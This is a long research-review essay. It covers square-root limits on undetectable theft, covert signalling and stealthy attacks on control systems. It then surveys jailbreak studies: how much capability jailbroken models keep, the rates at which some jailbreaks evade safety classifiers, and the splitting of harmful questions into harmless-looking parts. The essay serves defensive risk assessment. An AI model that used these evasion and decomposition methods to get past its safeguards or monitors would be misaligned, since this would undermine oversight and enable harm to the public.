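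| Stolen over 100 days (dollars) | Stolen over 10,000 days (dollars) | Chance of each mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20,000 | 46% |
| 10,000 | 100,000 | 31% |
| 20,000 | 200,000 | 16% |
| 40,000 | 400,000 | 2.3% |
| 60,000 | 600,000 | 0.1% |

A cashier who takes several times σ√n will almost certainly be caught, however the theft is spread out. No detector can do better than this test when the theft is the same every day.

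Few owners would accept the mistakes in the upper rows. An owner who tolerates a 1% chance of accusing an honest cashier can't make an accusation until the shortfall over 100 days reaches about $23,300. A cashier who has taken $10,000 over that period then has only about a 9% chance of being caught. The owner's tolerance for false positives changes how much a thief can take, but that amount still grows with the square root of n.

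The number of accounts can also serve as n. If a ring takes a little from each of 10,000 customers, the same limit applies, provided the bank adds up all their losses and honest customers' balances vary independently.

### Hidden messages, radio signals and stolen computing time

The law was first worked out in steganography, which means hiding a message in an innocent-looking file such as a photograph. The sender alters some pixels, and a detector looks for statistical traces of the changes. According to Ker's *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems* (2010), the first suggestion that the length of a safe message grows more slowly than the image came in 2004, the square-root conjecture in 2005 and the first proof in 2006.

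In the simplest version, an image consists of n independent random bits, and about m of them carry the message. As images get larger, some detector becomes almost perfect if m grows faster than √n, but every detector becomes almost useless if m grows more slowly.

Neighbouring pixels in a real photograph resemble each other, so they are not independent. Filler, Ker and Fridrich (2009), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers*, proved that the law still holds in a model where each pixel depends on the one before. Ker, Pevný and colleagues (2008), in *The square root law of steganographic capacity*, tested three real hiding methods against four detectors, and the results closely matched the law. But according to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), the law can't be used as it stands, because a smooth image hides much less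 than a textured one of the same size.

Bash, Goeckel and Towsley (2012), in *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels*, proved a similar law for radio. Their sender hides a weak signal in the background noise that a warden's receiver picks up. To stay hidden over n symbols, the sender has to keep the signal's power proportional to 1/√n. At such low power, the information in each symbol is roughly proportional to the power, so the message can contain only about √n bits. If the sender sends more, either the recipient can't decode it reliably or the warden can detect it just by measuring the average power. Bash and colleagues trace both laws to the fact that the divergence grows with the square of a small change.

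Later work has mostly refined the constant in front of √n. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (Wang, Wornell and Zheng, 2015) derives it exactly for several kinds of channel. *Foundations of Future Communication Systems* (2026) describes Laura Luzzi's extension to noise that doesn't follow a bell curve.

*Square-Root Law for Covert Communication with Warden-Favorable Side Information* (Ahmadi, Deppe and colleagues, 2026) may offer the most useful refinement of the law for fraud. In this paper, the warden first subtracts everything predictable from the received signal. The law still holds, but the amount that can be hidden depends on the variation that remains. If the shop's owner can explain part of the variation by the weekday and the weather, and this reduces σ from $1,000 to $500, the cashier can hide only half as much.

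The law also applies to the theft of computing time. *Covert Cycle Stealing in a Single FIFO Server* (2020) studies an intruder who secretly runs jobs on someone else's server. *Fundamental Limits of Covert queueing under Busy-Period Observations* (2026) proves that the number of extra jobs an intruder can hide from an owner who watches the server's busy periods is again of order √n.

### When the theft could start on any day

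The owner in the example runs one test after a fixed number of days, but a bank monitors accounts all the time and doesn't know when a theft might begin. The standard tool for this is a cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which keeps a running score that rises when takings are suspiciously low and falls when they are good, but never drops below zero. The CUSUM raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold.

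Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, worked out how much damage an attacker can do before a CUSUM detector raises an alarm. If the average time between false alarms is γ, the attacker does the most damage when the effect per day is of order 1/√γ, and the total damage is then of order √γ.

The table applies their formulas to the shop, with one false positive every 400 days on average.

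| Stolen per day (dollars) | Average days until the alarm | Average total stolen (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 352 | 3,500 |
| 50 | 225 | 11,300 |
| 165 | 93 | 15,400 |
| 500 | 24 | 12,100 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 8,700 |

A cashier who steals a lot each day gets caught too soon, while one who steals very little lasts almost until the next false positive but takes little in total. Stealing about 165 dollars a day gives the highest expected total. If the owner wants a false positive only every 1,600 days, that highest expected total doubles to about 30,700 dollars.

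These figures favour the owner, because they assume that the CUSUM is tuned to the exact amount the cashier takes. The formulas also treat the takings as a continuous flow. *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026), by the same three researchers, analyses separate observations such as daily totals. The delay before the alarm grows only with the logarithm of γ if the thief takes a fixed amount, but a thief who knows γ and adapts to it can make the delay grow in proportion to γ.

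### Attacks on machines that stay within the noise

Engineers face the same problem with industrial control systems, the computers that run water plants and power grids. An attacker who takes over part of such a system can push it slowly towards a dangerous state while the sensor readings stay within their usual noise.

Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, proved a ceiling on the damage for one class of such attacks. The attacker can replace the commands sent to a machine, and the controller sees only noisy sensor readings, which it compares with its own predictions. Damage means an increase in the controller's average squared prediction error. An attack is ε-stealthy if no detector that reliably catches it can make its rate of false positives shrink faster than e^(−εn) over n steps. With one sensor, the attack can raise the average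 squared gap between prediction and reading by at most a share u, where

u − ln(1 + u) = 2ε.

When ε is 0.001, u is about 6%, rising to 21% at 0.01 and 77% at 0.1. When ε is zero, u is also zero, so an attack that leaves no statistical trace does no damage of this kind. For many systems, Bai and colleagues also construct an attack that reaches the ceiling, so no lower ceiling holds for those systems.

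The name "ε-stealthy" is a little misleading, because ε limits the evidence in each step, and that evidence accumulates. With an ε of 0.01, a detector could catch the attack after 1,000 steps with a false positive rate of around e^(−10), or 1 in 22,000. An attacker who wants to stay hidden for n steps has to keep the total evidence fixed, so ε must fall in proportion to 1/n. For small ε the extra error is about 2√ε, so the damage per step falls in proportion to 1/√n. The total damage over n steps therefore grows with √n, as it did for the cashier.

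Researchers have since used this trade-off to study both attacks and detection. *Optimal Design of Stealthy Attacks in Partially Observed Linear Systems* (2026) calculates the best attacks on systems that run continuously, and *Stealthy bias injection attack detection based on Kullback-Leibler divergence* (2026) covers detecting attacks that add a constant error.

Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, take a more practical approach. They assume an attacker who knows the detector completely and always stays just below its threshold. The share of attacks caught, the usual measure of a detector, is then always zero, so they propose plotting the most damage an undetected attacker can do per unit of time against the average time between false positives. The better detector allows less damage for the same rate of false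 positives.

They used this measure to compare tests that judge each reading separately, which most earlier research had used, with tests that accumulate evidence. In a room-sized water treatment plant, the attacker falsified a tank's readings to make it overflow. A CUSUM, which accumulates evidence, could prevent any spill with a false positive about every 170 minutes. A test that judged each reading separately could do so only with a very low threshold, which caused many more false positives. The CUSUM also did better on data from a large working water facility and in a simulated power grid, except at extremely low thresholds. However, a false positive every 170 minutes is still about eight a day, and the staff of a real plant might soon start to ignore them.

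The attacker's total damage in these tests could still grow in proportion to time. Urbina and colleagues' version of CUSUM adds up the gaps rₖ between predicted and reported readings, but subtracts a fixed allowance b at each step so that ordinary noise doesn't set it off:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + |rₖ| − b).

Once the score S is at the threshold, an attacker who controls the sensor can keep reporting a gap of exactly b forever. The cashier can't do this, because the cashier doesn't control the shop's random ups and downs. In the attack on the water's acidity, a better model of the plant slowed the attack, but given enough time the attacker could always reach a dangerous level.

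The way a plant reacts to errors can also limit the damage. In the simulated power grid, the attacker took over the equipment that adjusts the frequency. A controller that responded to the sum of past errors eventually cancelled the attack's effect, although the attack could still cause a large temporary deviation.

### When the square-root limit disappears

The shop owner has to know what normal takings are. If the owner knows the average only to within 100 dollars, the cashier can take 100 dollars a day indefinitely, because the owner can't tell theft from a slightly lower average. Over 10,000 days that comes to a million dollars. An owner who knew the average exactly would almost certainly have noticed a theft of 400,000 dollars over that time. More data help only if they show what the average would be without theft. An owner who keeps updating the average from recent takings may even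 learn to treat the theft as normal, as the bank detectors in Paladini and colleagues' experiments learned to accept undetected frauds.

Radio engineers exploit this uncertainty. ZivariFard, Wang and Ashikhmin (2026), in *From Classical to Quantum Channels*, list several ways to send an amount of hidden information proportional to n. For example, the warden may be unsure how noisy the channel is, or a friendly jammer may add noise that the warden can't predict. Ahmadi and colleagues explicitly exclude lasting uncertainty of this kind from their proof.

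The limit also disappears if the attacker can imitate normal behaviour exactly. Suppose a warden's receiver shows "1" in 50% of readings when nobody is transmitting, 40% when the sender uses one signal, and 60% when the sender uses another. A sender who uses both signals equally often, in random-looking order, reproduces the normal 50%. If the recipient can tell the two signals apart, their order can carry a message of any length. ZivariFard and colleagues show that such a mixture always exists if the warden's receiver has only two possible readings and the sender has at least three signals and can choose which one counts as silence.

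In steganography, a sender who knows exactly how likely every possible image is could hide a message whose length grows in proportion to the image's size. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) therefore recommends taking the square-root law "with a pinch of salt", since researchers disagree about which models are realistic. Filler and colleagues thought perfect hiding was unlikely in digital media, because nobody knows the exact statistics of photographs. That objection is weaker for text written by a language model, because the model calculates the probability of each next word.

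Mixing two signals can hide a message because their effects on the record cancel out while the message survives. A thief who wants money can't use this trick, because the deviation the owner measures is the stolen sum itself. If the cashier steals 100 dollars and puts it back the next day, the record looks normal again, but the cashier has gained nothing.

In other systems, the payload can grow without a matching deviation in what the detector measures. Urbina and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls all of a plant's sensors and equipment can report normal readings while driving the plant into any state. Some machines also have internal movements that never affect their sensors, though Bai and colleagues exclude this case by assumption. Harmful information that an attacker gathers from many ordinary-looking answers may also accumulate without a matching deviation.

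## Does getting past a language model's safeguards make its answers less useful?

Disguising a question to get past a language model's safeguards may make the answer less useful, because the model that writes the answer also has to deal with the disguise. This differs from theft, where 5,000 dollars is worth the same however the thief disguised the transfer.

Suppose an attacker writes a forbidden question in a code that the safeguard classifier can't read. The model has to decode the question, follow instructions about how to reply, and perhaps write its answer in code too. If it decodes 80% of such questions correctly and would get 90% of them right in plain text, it will get only about 72% right (ignoring lucky guesses), even if the code causes no other errors. The attacker could instead hide the question in a long invented scenario, which gives the model more to keep track of, or reword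 it, which can lose a detail that the answer depends on.

The jailbreak tax is how much less useful a model's answers become when an attacker gets past its safeguards. If the tax were always large, safeguards would limit even the attackers who got past them, since those attackers would in effect be using a much weaker model.

### Answers that complied but didn't help

Early research on jailbreaks mostly counted how often a model stopped refusing. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a jailbreak that translated requests into Scots Gaelic. The jailbreak's inventors reported a 43% success rate against OpenAI's GPT-4 and printed the start of an answer that looked like bomb instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried it, the full answers were mostly empty or incoherent and contained nothing usable about explosives.

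They proposed scoring each answer by

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing)/2,

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. They compared this with human ratings of 1,361 answers. A language model applying the formula overrated the answers by only 0.01 on average, whereas a program that merely looked for phrases of refusal overrated them by 0.48.

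A jailbroken model may answer poorly because it is still partly refusing or because the jailbreak has made it less capable. To separate these causes, Souly and colleagues applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model that already answers harmful requests, so any drop in quality had to come from the jailbreak. They also tested the jailbreaks on OpenAI's GPT-4o with 171 harmless exam questions, which it had no reason to refuse. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at overcoming refusals tended to produce worse answers. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024) also warned that jailbroken answers can contain invented facts or instructions that don't work.

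Even so, an attacker who tried all 37 jailbreaks on each forbidden question and kept the best answer would have scored between 0.95 and 0.99, depending on the model. But Souly and colleagues had chosen easy questions, which a person with internet access could answer well within an hour, so a model could lose a good deal of ability and still answer them.

### Teaching a model to refuse harmless questions

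Only an expert can judge whether a harmful answer would work, and even an expert can't tell how much better it would have been without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) made the first systematic measurement of this loss by getting models to refuse harmless questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models to refuse biology or maths questions. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded maths problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking, so that the model's own safeguards made it refuse.

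They then applied eight jailbreaks and calculated

jailbreak tax = (B − J)/B.

B is the model's accuracy before anyone made it refuse, and J is its accuracy through the jailbreak, counting only the questions it answers. Leaving out refusals separates the damage to the answers from the chance that the jailbreak fails, so a jailbreak that almost never works can still have a tax of zero.

Across five sets of questions, the largest loss of accuracy was 92%. The medium-sized Llama normally solved 94% of a set of school maths problems, but one jailbreak cut its accuracy by 91%, to about 8%. That jailbreak uses a second language model to rewrite the request repeatedly until the first one answers. Souly and colleagues had found the same method to be among the most effective. The results may differ because a reworded open question can still get a good answer, while a maths problem has only one right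 answer and a small change can ruin it.

The model kept nearly all its accuracy under other jailbreaks, in which the attacker overrode the instruction to refuse, retrained the model, or first showed it a long series of examples. The last method worked on fewer than a fifth of the biology questions, so it was of limited use even though it barely reduced accuracy. Overall, Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much it reduced accuracy.

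Models trained to refuse one subject did as well as before on others, so the refusal training didn't cause the loss. Strange wording doesn't explain it either. For Claude, Nikolić and colleagues compared the problems about bombs with versions about unicorns and magic potions, and still found a loss of up to 26% from jailbreaks that almost always worked. In one problem about pay rises, a jailbroken model showed all its working but misapplied some of the rises and got 7 instead of 20. Someone who didn't already know the answer could easily have believed it.

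Two findings suggested that the loss of accuracy from jailbreaking might persist. The largest Llama model, with 405 billion parameters, generally lost about as much as the one with 8 billion. The loss wasn't larger on harder problems either. The rewriting jailbreak removed over 80% of the accuracy on the hardest competition problems, compared with 91% on school problems.

### Stronger models lose less

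A year later, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, tested five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6, with 28 jailbreaks. Many came from specialist testers or from outsiders whom the company pays to report weaknesses, so they were closer to what real safeguards face than most published attacks. Nineteen encoded the request, and the others used methods such as role play and false instructions.

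The models answered five sets of harmless multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. For each combination of model, jailbreak and question set, Zhu and colleagues tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They did the same without a jailbreak to get the normal accuracy. They measured the loss with the formula above, but included every question and counted refusals and garbled replies as wrong.

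The table shows the share of its normal accuracy that each model lost, averaged over the jailbreaks and calculated from the reported accuracies. The question sets are ordered from the one where step-by-step reasoning helps least to the one where it helps most.

| Model | Biology recall (WMDP) | Lab procedures (ProtocolQA) | Virology (VCT) | DNA cloning (CloningScenarios) | Graduate science (GPQA) | Average |
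|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 30% | 32% | 31% | 39% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 14% | 18% | 34% | 30% | 27% | 24.3% |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 10% | 11% | 21% | 27% | 24% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 7% | 6% | 11% | 17% | 18% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6% | 4% | 12% | 17% | 17% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 2% | 0% | 6% | 25% | 6% | 7.7% |

With maximum thinking, a setting in which the model reasons at length before it answers, a jailbroken Opus 4.6 was more accurate on every set than Sonnet 4.5 was without a jailbreak. An attacker who got past the strongest model's safeguards therefore got better answers than an honest user of the weaker model.

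The cloning questions are the exception to the trend. Without them, the strongest model's average loss would be 3.5% instead of 7.7%. More thinking raised its normal accuracy on this set from 76% to 97% but its jailbroken accuracy only from 63% to 73%, so the attacker got better answers even though the loss from jailbreaking grew. These questions are long, and the typical jailbreak added about 16,000 tokens (short pieces of text) to each, at least seven times as many as on any other set. The set also seems small, since the normal accuracies all fit a total of 33 questions, which would make each question worth three percentage points.

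Stronger models lose less accuracy when jailbroken mainly because they are better at decoding. On the graduate science questions, Zhu and colleagues found that models did much better when they had decoded the question successfully, and that Opus 4.5 could read several codes that Haiku 4.5 could not. Jailbreaks that added more text also reduced accuracy more, but how unusual the text looked made no clear difference.

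Jailbreaks reduced performance more on questions that need reasoning than on those that need only recall. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on graduate science and 12.0% on biology recall. A model that has to deal with a jailbreak may have less capacity left for the problem, and a small mistake early in a chain of reasoning can make the later steps wrong. Zhu and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but they cite a study in which models could translate a code accurately but reasoned badly when they had to write their reasoning in it.

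The researchers acknowledge that five question sets are little evidence for such a pattern. For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, ranking the sets by lost accuracy gives nearly the same order as ranking them by how much reasoning helps, with a rank correlation of 0.9 (a perfect match would be 1). For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the correlation is only 0.6, because that model lost little accuracy on graduate science.

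### Why the two studies disagree about stronger models

Nikolić and colleagues may have tested models too weak to show the jailbreak tax falling. Their largest Llama normally answered 83% of the WMDP questions correctly, about the same as Haiku 4.5, the weakest model that Zhu and colleagues tested. The tax could stay roughly level up to that capability and fall in stronger models.

The Claude tests also used different jailbreaks. Two-thirds of them used codes, where a better model has an obvious advantage. All of them put the question into a fixed template, so none were the rewriting attacks that had done the most damage to the Llama models. The falling average is therefore good evidence about codes and templates, but it doesn't show that a strong model would still answer well after another model had rewritten the question.

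### Accuracy kept and alarms avoided

A jailbreak that barely lowers a model's accuracy is useful to an attacker only if it also gets past the classifier, and most of the 28 didn't. Zhu and colleagues measured evasion on the three models that Anthropic protects with its classifiers, Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. They applied each jailbreak to 25 harmful biology requests and gave each request and reply to the latest classifier in use. The evasion rate is the share of these exchanges that the classifier didn't block. They plotted this rate against the accuracy lost on the harmless questions.

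Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded the classifier, whether they reduced the model's accuracy a lot or a little. Some complex codes evaded the classifier 52% to 92% of the time but reduced accuracy by about a third. A jailbreak based on false instructions evaded the classifier 84% of the time on two of the models and reduced accuracy by 10% to 14%. The strongest automated attack evaded the classifier 92% to 100% of the time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%, including 2% on Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking.

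An attack's rough value is its evasion rate multiplied by the share of accuracy the model keeps. This is the fraction of the model's normal accuracy that an attacker can expect from one request, if a blocked request is worth nothing.

| Attack | Evasion rate | Accuracy kept | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest automated attack | 92–100% | over 95% | over 0.87 |
| False instructions (two models) | 84% | 86–90% | 0.72–0.76 |
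| Complex codes | 52–92% | about 67% | 0.35–0.61 |

An attacker needs only one good jailbreak, so the losses from the others don't limit what an attacker can get. Without the strongest attack, the table would suggest that safeguards still take a quarter or more of the model's usefulness from anyone who evades them. The average loss of 7.7% is also misleading, because it includes many jailbreaks that the classifier would have stopped.

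An attacker might still have to give up more accuracy to get a lower harmfulness score from the classifier. Zhu and colleagues tested this by comparing 135 versions of the strongest attack on Sonnet 4.5. The versions that the classifier scored as less harmful did not reduce accuracy more than the others, and the correlation between the score and the accuracy loss was −0.07. Only six versions were in the lowest-scoring group, so the test could have missed a modest extra loss there.

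At the bank that adds up transfers, stealing more raises the detector's score. But in these tests on a language model, one attack gets nearly all of the model's normal accuracy while usually staying below the threshold. So for these tests, no valid evasion bound can be much lower than that normal accuracy.

### What the product leaves out

The evasion rate was measured on harmful requests and the accuracy on harmless ones, so multiplying them assumes that the harmful requests that get through lose as much accuracy as the harmless ones did. If the disguise that hides a request best is also the hardest to decode, an attacker would get fewer correct answers than the product suggests.

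It also treats each request as a single attempt. If an attacker can retry freely and each attempt is independent, an evasion rate of 52% means about two attempts per answer on average, and the accuracy kept matters far more than the evasion rate. But if the developer closes accounts after a few alarms, the evasion rate matters more than the product implies. If a project takes 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of passing, the chance that the classifier blocks none of them is 19% at an evasion rate of 92% and 3% at 84%.

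Mistakes add up in a similar way. If a project needs ten correct answers in a row, losing 5% of the accuracy on each one lowers the chance of getting all ten right by 40%. Losing a third on each one lowers it by 98%. An attacker who can check the answers will do better than this, which helps experts more than beginners. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks gives a lower rating for "capability gain" if only some of a jailbreak's outputs work and only an expert can pick them out, because the attacker then has to supply the judgment that the model was supposed to provide.

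The same scale can be used to compare the jailbroken model with the tools an attacker already has, which the product also leaves out. If Opus 4.6 without maximum thinking lost a third of its accuracy on the graduate science questions, it would fall from 86% to 57%, below the 65% that Haiku 4.5 reaches without a jailbreak. An attacker who could get a model like Haiku with weak safeguards would be better off using it. Such alternatives are improving. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.3, a strong Chinese model, 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work at Anthropic, which competes with the model's maker. If their result is right, a large loss of accuracy from jailbreaking other models would lead some attackers to use GLM-5.3 instead, and they would still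 have a capable model.

The product also leaves out the work of finding a jailbreak that evades the classifier, which may hinder an attacker far more than the lost accuracy does.

### How well the tests represent real misuse

The evasion rates are imprecise because the test used only 25 harmful requests. A rate of 92% means 23 of the 25, which is compatible with a true rate between about 74% and 99%. For the 84% rate, the range is about 64% to 96%. These ranges overlap too much to establish that the strongest attack evades the classifier more often than its nearest rival. The products in the table are just as uncertain, although the strongest attack would still have a product of about 0.7 even if its true rate were 74%.

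Multiple-choice questions make the loss from jailbreaking look smaller, because a model that guesses among four options still gets 25% right on average. Haiku 4.5 fell from 82.2% to 55.1% on the biology recall questions, a relative loss of 33%. If we subtract 25 points from both scores, the loss becomes 47%. For Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, the same correction raises the loss only from 2.3% to 3.2%, so guessing doesn't explain why the strongest model lost so little.

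The multiple-choice format may have helped the jailbroken models in another way. In half of the ten ways of asking, the model reasoned about the question first and then received the possible answers in a second, plain-text message. A person seeking harmful instructions has no such list, and the classifier could read it if they did. An attacker also needs a complete procedure that works, which a model may be unable to write even when it can pick the right option.

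Other researchers have tried to grade harmful answers directly. *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (2026) proposes comparing each answer with a reference answer to judge whether it is correct and substantial as well as harmful. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) describes JADES, a method that splits a harmful question into parts, grades the answer to each part on a five-level scale and weights the grades by importance. These methods suit long answers better than a multiple-choice test does, but whoever grades the answer, human or model, still has to know whether it would work, which is the problem that led Nikolić and colleagues to use harmless questions.

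### A larger loss on longer tasks

The best evidence that a substantial tax remains is a preliminary test of Opus 4.6 as an agent. The model was given 30 open-ended biology tasks and could search the web, use other tools and delegate work to copies of itself. Zhu and colleagues used a version without refusal training so that refusals wouldn't affect the results. It scored 58.6% without a jailbreak, and nine jailbreaks lowered this by 40% on average, to about 35%. On the single questions, the same model had lost only 8% to 15%.

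The damage ranged from under 2% for one simple code to 76% for a jailbreak that used many examples. The strongest automated attack did much worse here than on single questions. Zhu and colleagues blame this on a part of the attack that distracted the model from its task, and they expect an attacker could adapt the attack.

Keeping a long task hidden was harder than hiding one question. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and then did everything else in plain text, where a monitor would have seen it. When made to continue in code, it did so in only about 28% to 77% of its turns, depending on the code. These attempts would probably have set off an alarm, so the 40% loss of accuracy doesn't show how much a successful disguise would lose. Staying in code throughout might reduce accuracy further, while a more skilful attacker might find a disguise that reduces it less.

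Nikolić and colleagues cite contrary evidence from earlier work on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, whose developers found that a jailbreak did little damage to the model's abilities. But the developers tested only one jailbreak, and a single jailbreak can do little damage even when the average damage is high, as the code that did almost none in the biology test shows.

### Advice for safety cases

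Zhu and colleagues advise developers writing safety cases (structured arguments that justify releasing a model) not to count on jailbreaks making the model much less capable. A risk assessment should assume that a jailbroken model can give as much harmful help as the original, unless someone has tested that particular combination of model, jailbreak and task.

This advice seems right even though the evidence has gaps. A developer who wrongly assumes a large tax may release a model that is more dangerous than expected, and one attack with a small tax is enough to make that assumption wrong. The advice still lets a developer lower its risk estimate for long tasks, where the loss may be real, if it measures the loss first. Zhu and colleagues also had little reason to exaggerate, since their strongest result is that an attack gets past their own employer's safeguards.

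They tested only Claude models. They expect the trend to hold for others, but nobody appears to have repeated the measurement on another company's latest models or on Claude Fable 5 and its successors. Outside tests of newer safeguards have measured something else. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, compares four models by how much it costs to jailbreak them reliably.

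## Can harmful help be gathered through requests that each look harmless?

A jailbreak disguises a forbidden question, but an attacker can also avoid asking it. Many harmful projects consist largely of ordinary steps, and a language model will usually help with a step if the request doesn't reveal the project. Asking for each step in a separate conversation is equivalent to structuring. A safeguard classifier that scores one exchange at a time doesn't evaluate the steps together, so it can miss the project, just as the invented bank missed a theft split into four transfers.

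Money is much easier to put back together than answers, though. Twenty deposits of 5,000 dollars make 100,000 dollars in any order, but answers may repeat each other, and all of them may be worthless if they leave out the one step that matters. Somebody also has to divide the project sensibly and fit the answers together, which takes some of the expertise that the attacker wanted from the model.

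An attacker can give part of the task to a weaker model. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, gave the difficult but harmless-looking steps to a strong model with safeguards, and the easy but openly harmful ones to a weak model without them. Together the two models produced hacking scripts and manipulative tweets far more often than either did alone.

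### Measuring a leak in bits

Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, worked out what it would take to put a ceiling on this kind of attack. Their attacker infers the answer to a harmful question from replies that are each acceptable, so they measure how far the replies change the attacker's beliefs. If the attacker gives the correct answer a probability of p beforehand and p′ afterwards, the leak in bits is

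p′ × log₂(p′/p).

An attacker whose confidence in the correct answer rises from 10% to 90% gains 2.85 bits. A rise from 0.1% to 0.9% is also ninefold, but it yields only 0.03 bits, and the attacker would still almost certainly pick a wrong answer.

In a test of such attacks, a small model split biology and chemistry questions that a filter would flag into parts, and put the parts to a larger model behind that filter. With one choice of small model, the average leakage score for biology was 0.95, compared with 0.43 for a jailbreak that keeps rewriting the forbidden question. The filter raised 0.34 flags per attack, compared with 1.15 for the jailbreak. The advantage was smaller for chemistry, and with this small model it could have been due to chance.

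The proposed defence is to cap the average leak from any single answer at some amount L, even for the worst possible question. Glukhov and colleagues prove that a fixed set of k questions then leaks at most

k × L + a term for dependence between the answers.

The second term has no equivalent for bank deposits. Suppose one reply contains a random number and another contains the sum of that number and the code to a safe. Neither reply alone reveals anything about the code, but anyone who has both can subtract to find it. The term is zero if, once the harmful answer is fixed, one reply doesn't help to predict another. Ten replies then leak at most ten times as much as one.

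### How many answers the attacker needs

Suppose an attacker needs to find the one correct setting among about a million (2²⁰) equally likely ones, which takes 20 bits of information. If the developer limits each answer to revealing half a bit and the answers are independent, the attacker needs at least 20/0.5 = 40 answers. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) uses the same calculation.

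An attacker who tolerates some risk of error may need fewer. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, derive a minimum for an attacker who chooses among K possibilities and accepts a chance e of being wrong:

number of answers ≥ [(1 − e) × log₂K − 1] / L.

With a 10% chance of error, this comes to (0.9 × 20 − 1)/0.5 = 34 answers.

Half a bit is a very strict cap. A single "yes" or "no" carries a whole bit if it rules out half of the possibilities, and a full answer to the attacker's question would leak all 20 bits. Glukhov and colleagues' defence keeps to the cap by randomly returning blanks. The model replies with a probability equal to the cap divided by the largest possible leak, which here is 0.5/20 = 2.5%. Honest users also get only one reply in 40, so the model loses 97.5% of its usefulness wherever the developer applies this defence.

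The attacker can ask the forbidden question repeatedly. If the model samples each response independently, it takes 40 attempts on average to get the full answer. But the cap limits only the average leak, and more than one attacker in five would have the full answer within ten attempts.

A cleverer defence could spare honest users whose questions have little to do with the harmful ones, but it couldn't spare everyone. Glukhov and colleagues prove that under any defence that keeps to the cap, the closer an honest user's question is to the attacker's, the less that user can learn. A vaccine researcher who needs the same fact as the attacker won't get it.

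The cap also requires the developer to know which questions are harmful and what attackers already believe. An attacker who has narrowed the million settings down to about a thousand needs only 10 more bits, or 20 answers. Above all, somebody has to count the answers. A cap of half a bit per answer does not stop an attacker who can collect 40 of them unnoticed, and it ignores whatever the attacker learns elsewhere. For a real project with many steps, it is hard to see how a developer could list the possible answers, let alone their probabilities. The cap does bound evasion, but no developer could easily put it into practice.

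### How well splitting works

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how much attackers gain by splitting a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. They needed questions that strong models could answer but would refuse, and that weak models without safeguards would get wrong. Of 4,800 candidates, 50 biology questions passed every filter. A small open-weight model (one anybody can download and run) then split each question, sent up to twelve requests to a strong model and chose an answer from the replies.

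The table gives the share of questions answered correctly for four of the seven strong models. Refusals count as wrong.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best of four jailbreaks | Split into parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |

Splitting questions into parts helped the attacker most against GPT-5, which resisted jailbreaks best. GPT-5 answered about 1% of the original questions but 48% of the parts. However, the questions were multiple-choice, and after a correction for guessing, the attacker gained only about a third of the benefit of knowing every answer.

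Splitting also gave worse results than asking outright on harmless questions that the strong model would answer anyway. An attacker who splits a question therefore loses some quality, something like a jailbreak tax, but the loss is worth accepting when the model would otherwise refuse.

Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared ways of delivering the same requests. They gave nine models two harmful projects, one involving online fraud and the other a weapon, and counted an attempt as successful if it produced at least half of what the project required. The success rate was 18.7% when all the requests came in one message, 26% when they came one after another in a conversation, and 37.4% when each went to a fresh session. Two of the models became no easier to misuse. Failures in separate sessions were less often due to refusals and more often due to other problems, such as an early step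 going wrong and leaving later steps without what they needed, which doesn't happen with a launderer's deposits.

### Adding up a conversation or an account

A developer can respond as banks do and look at the total. The simplest way is to have a monitor read the whole conversation. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) tested 17 monitors on about 6,200 simulated transcripts of AI agents at work. In 582 of these, the user had split a harmful goal into three to thirteen requests. The monitors that judged the agent's actions were good at ranking harmful transcripts above harmless ones, scoring 0.95 out of a possible 1.

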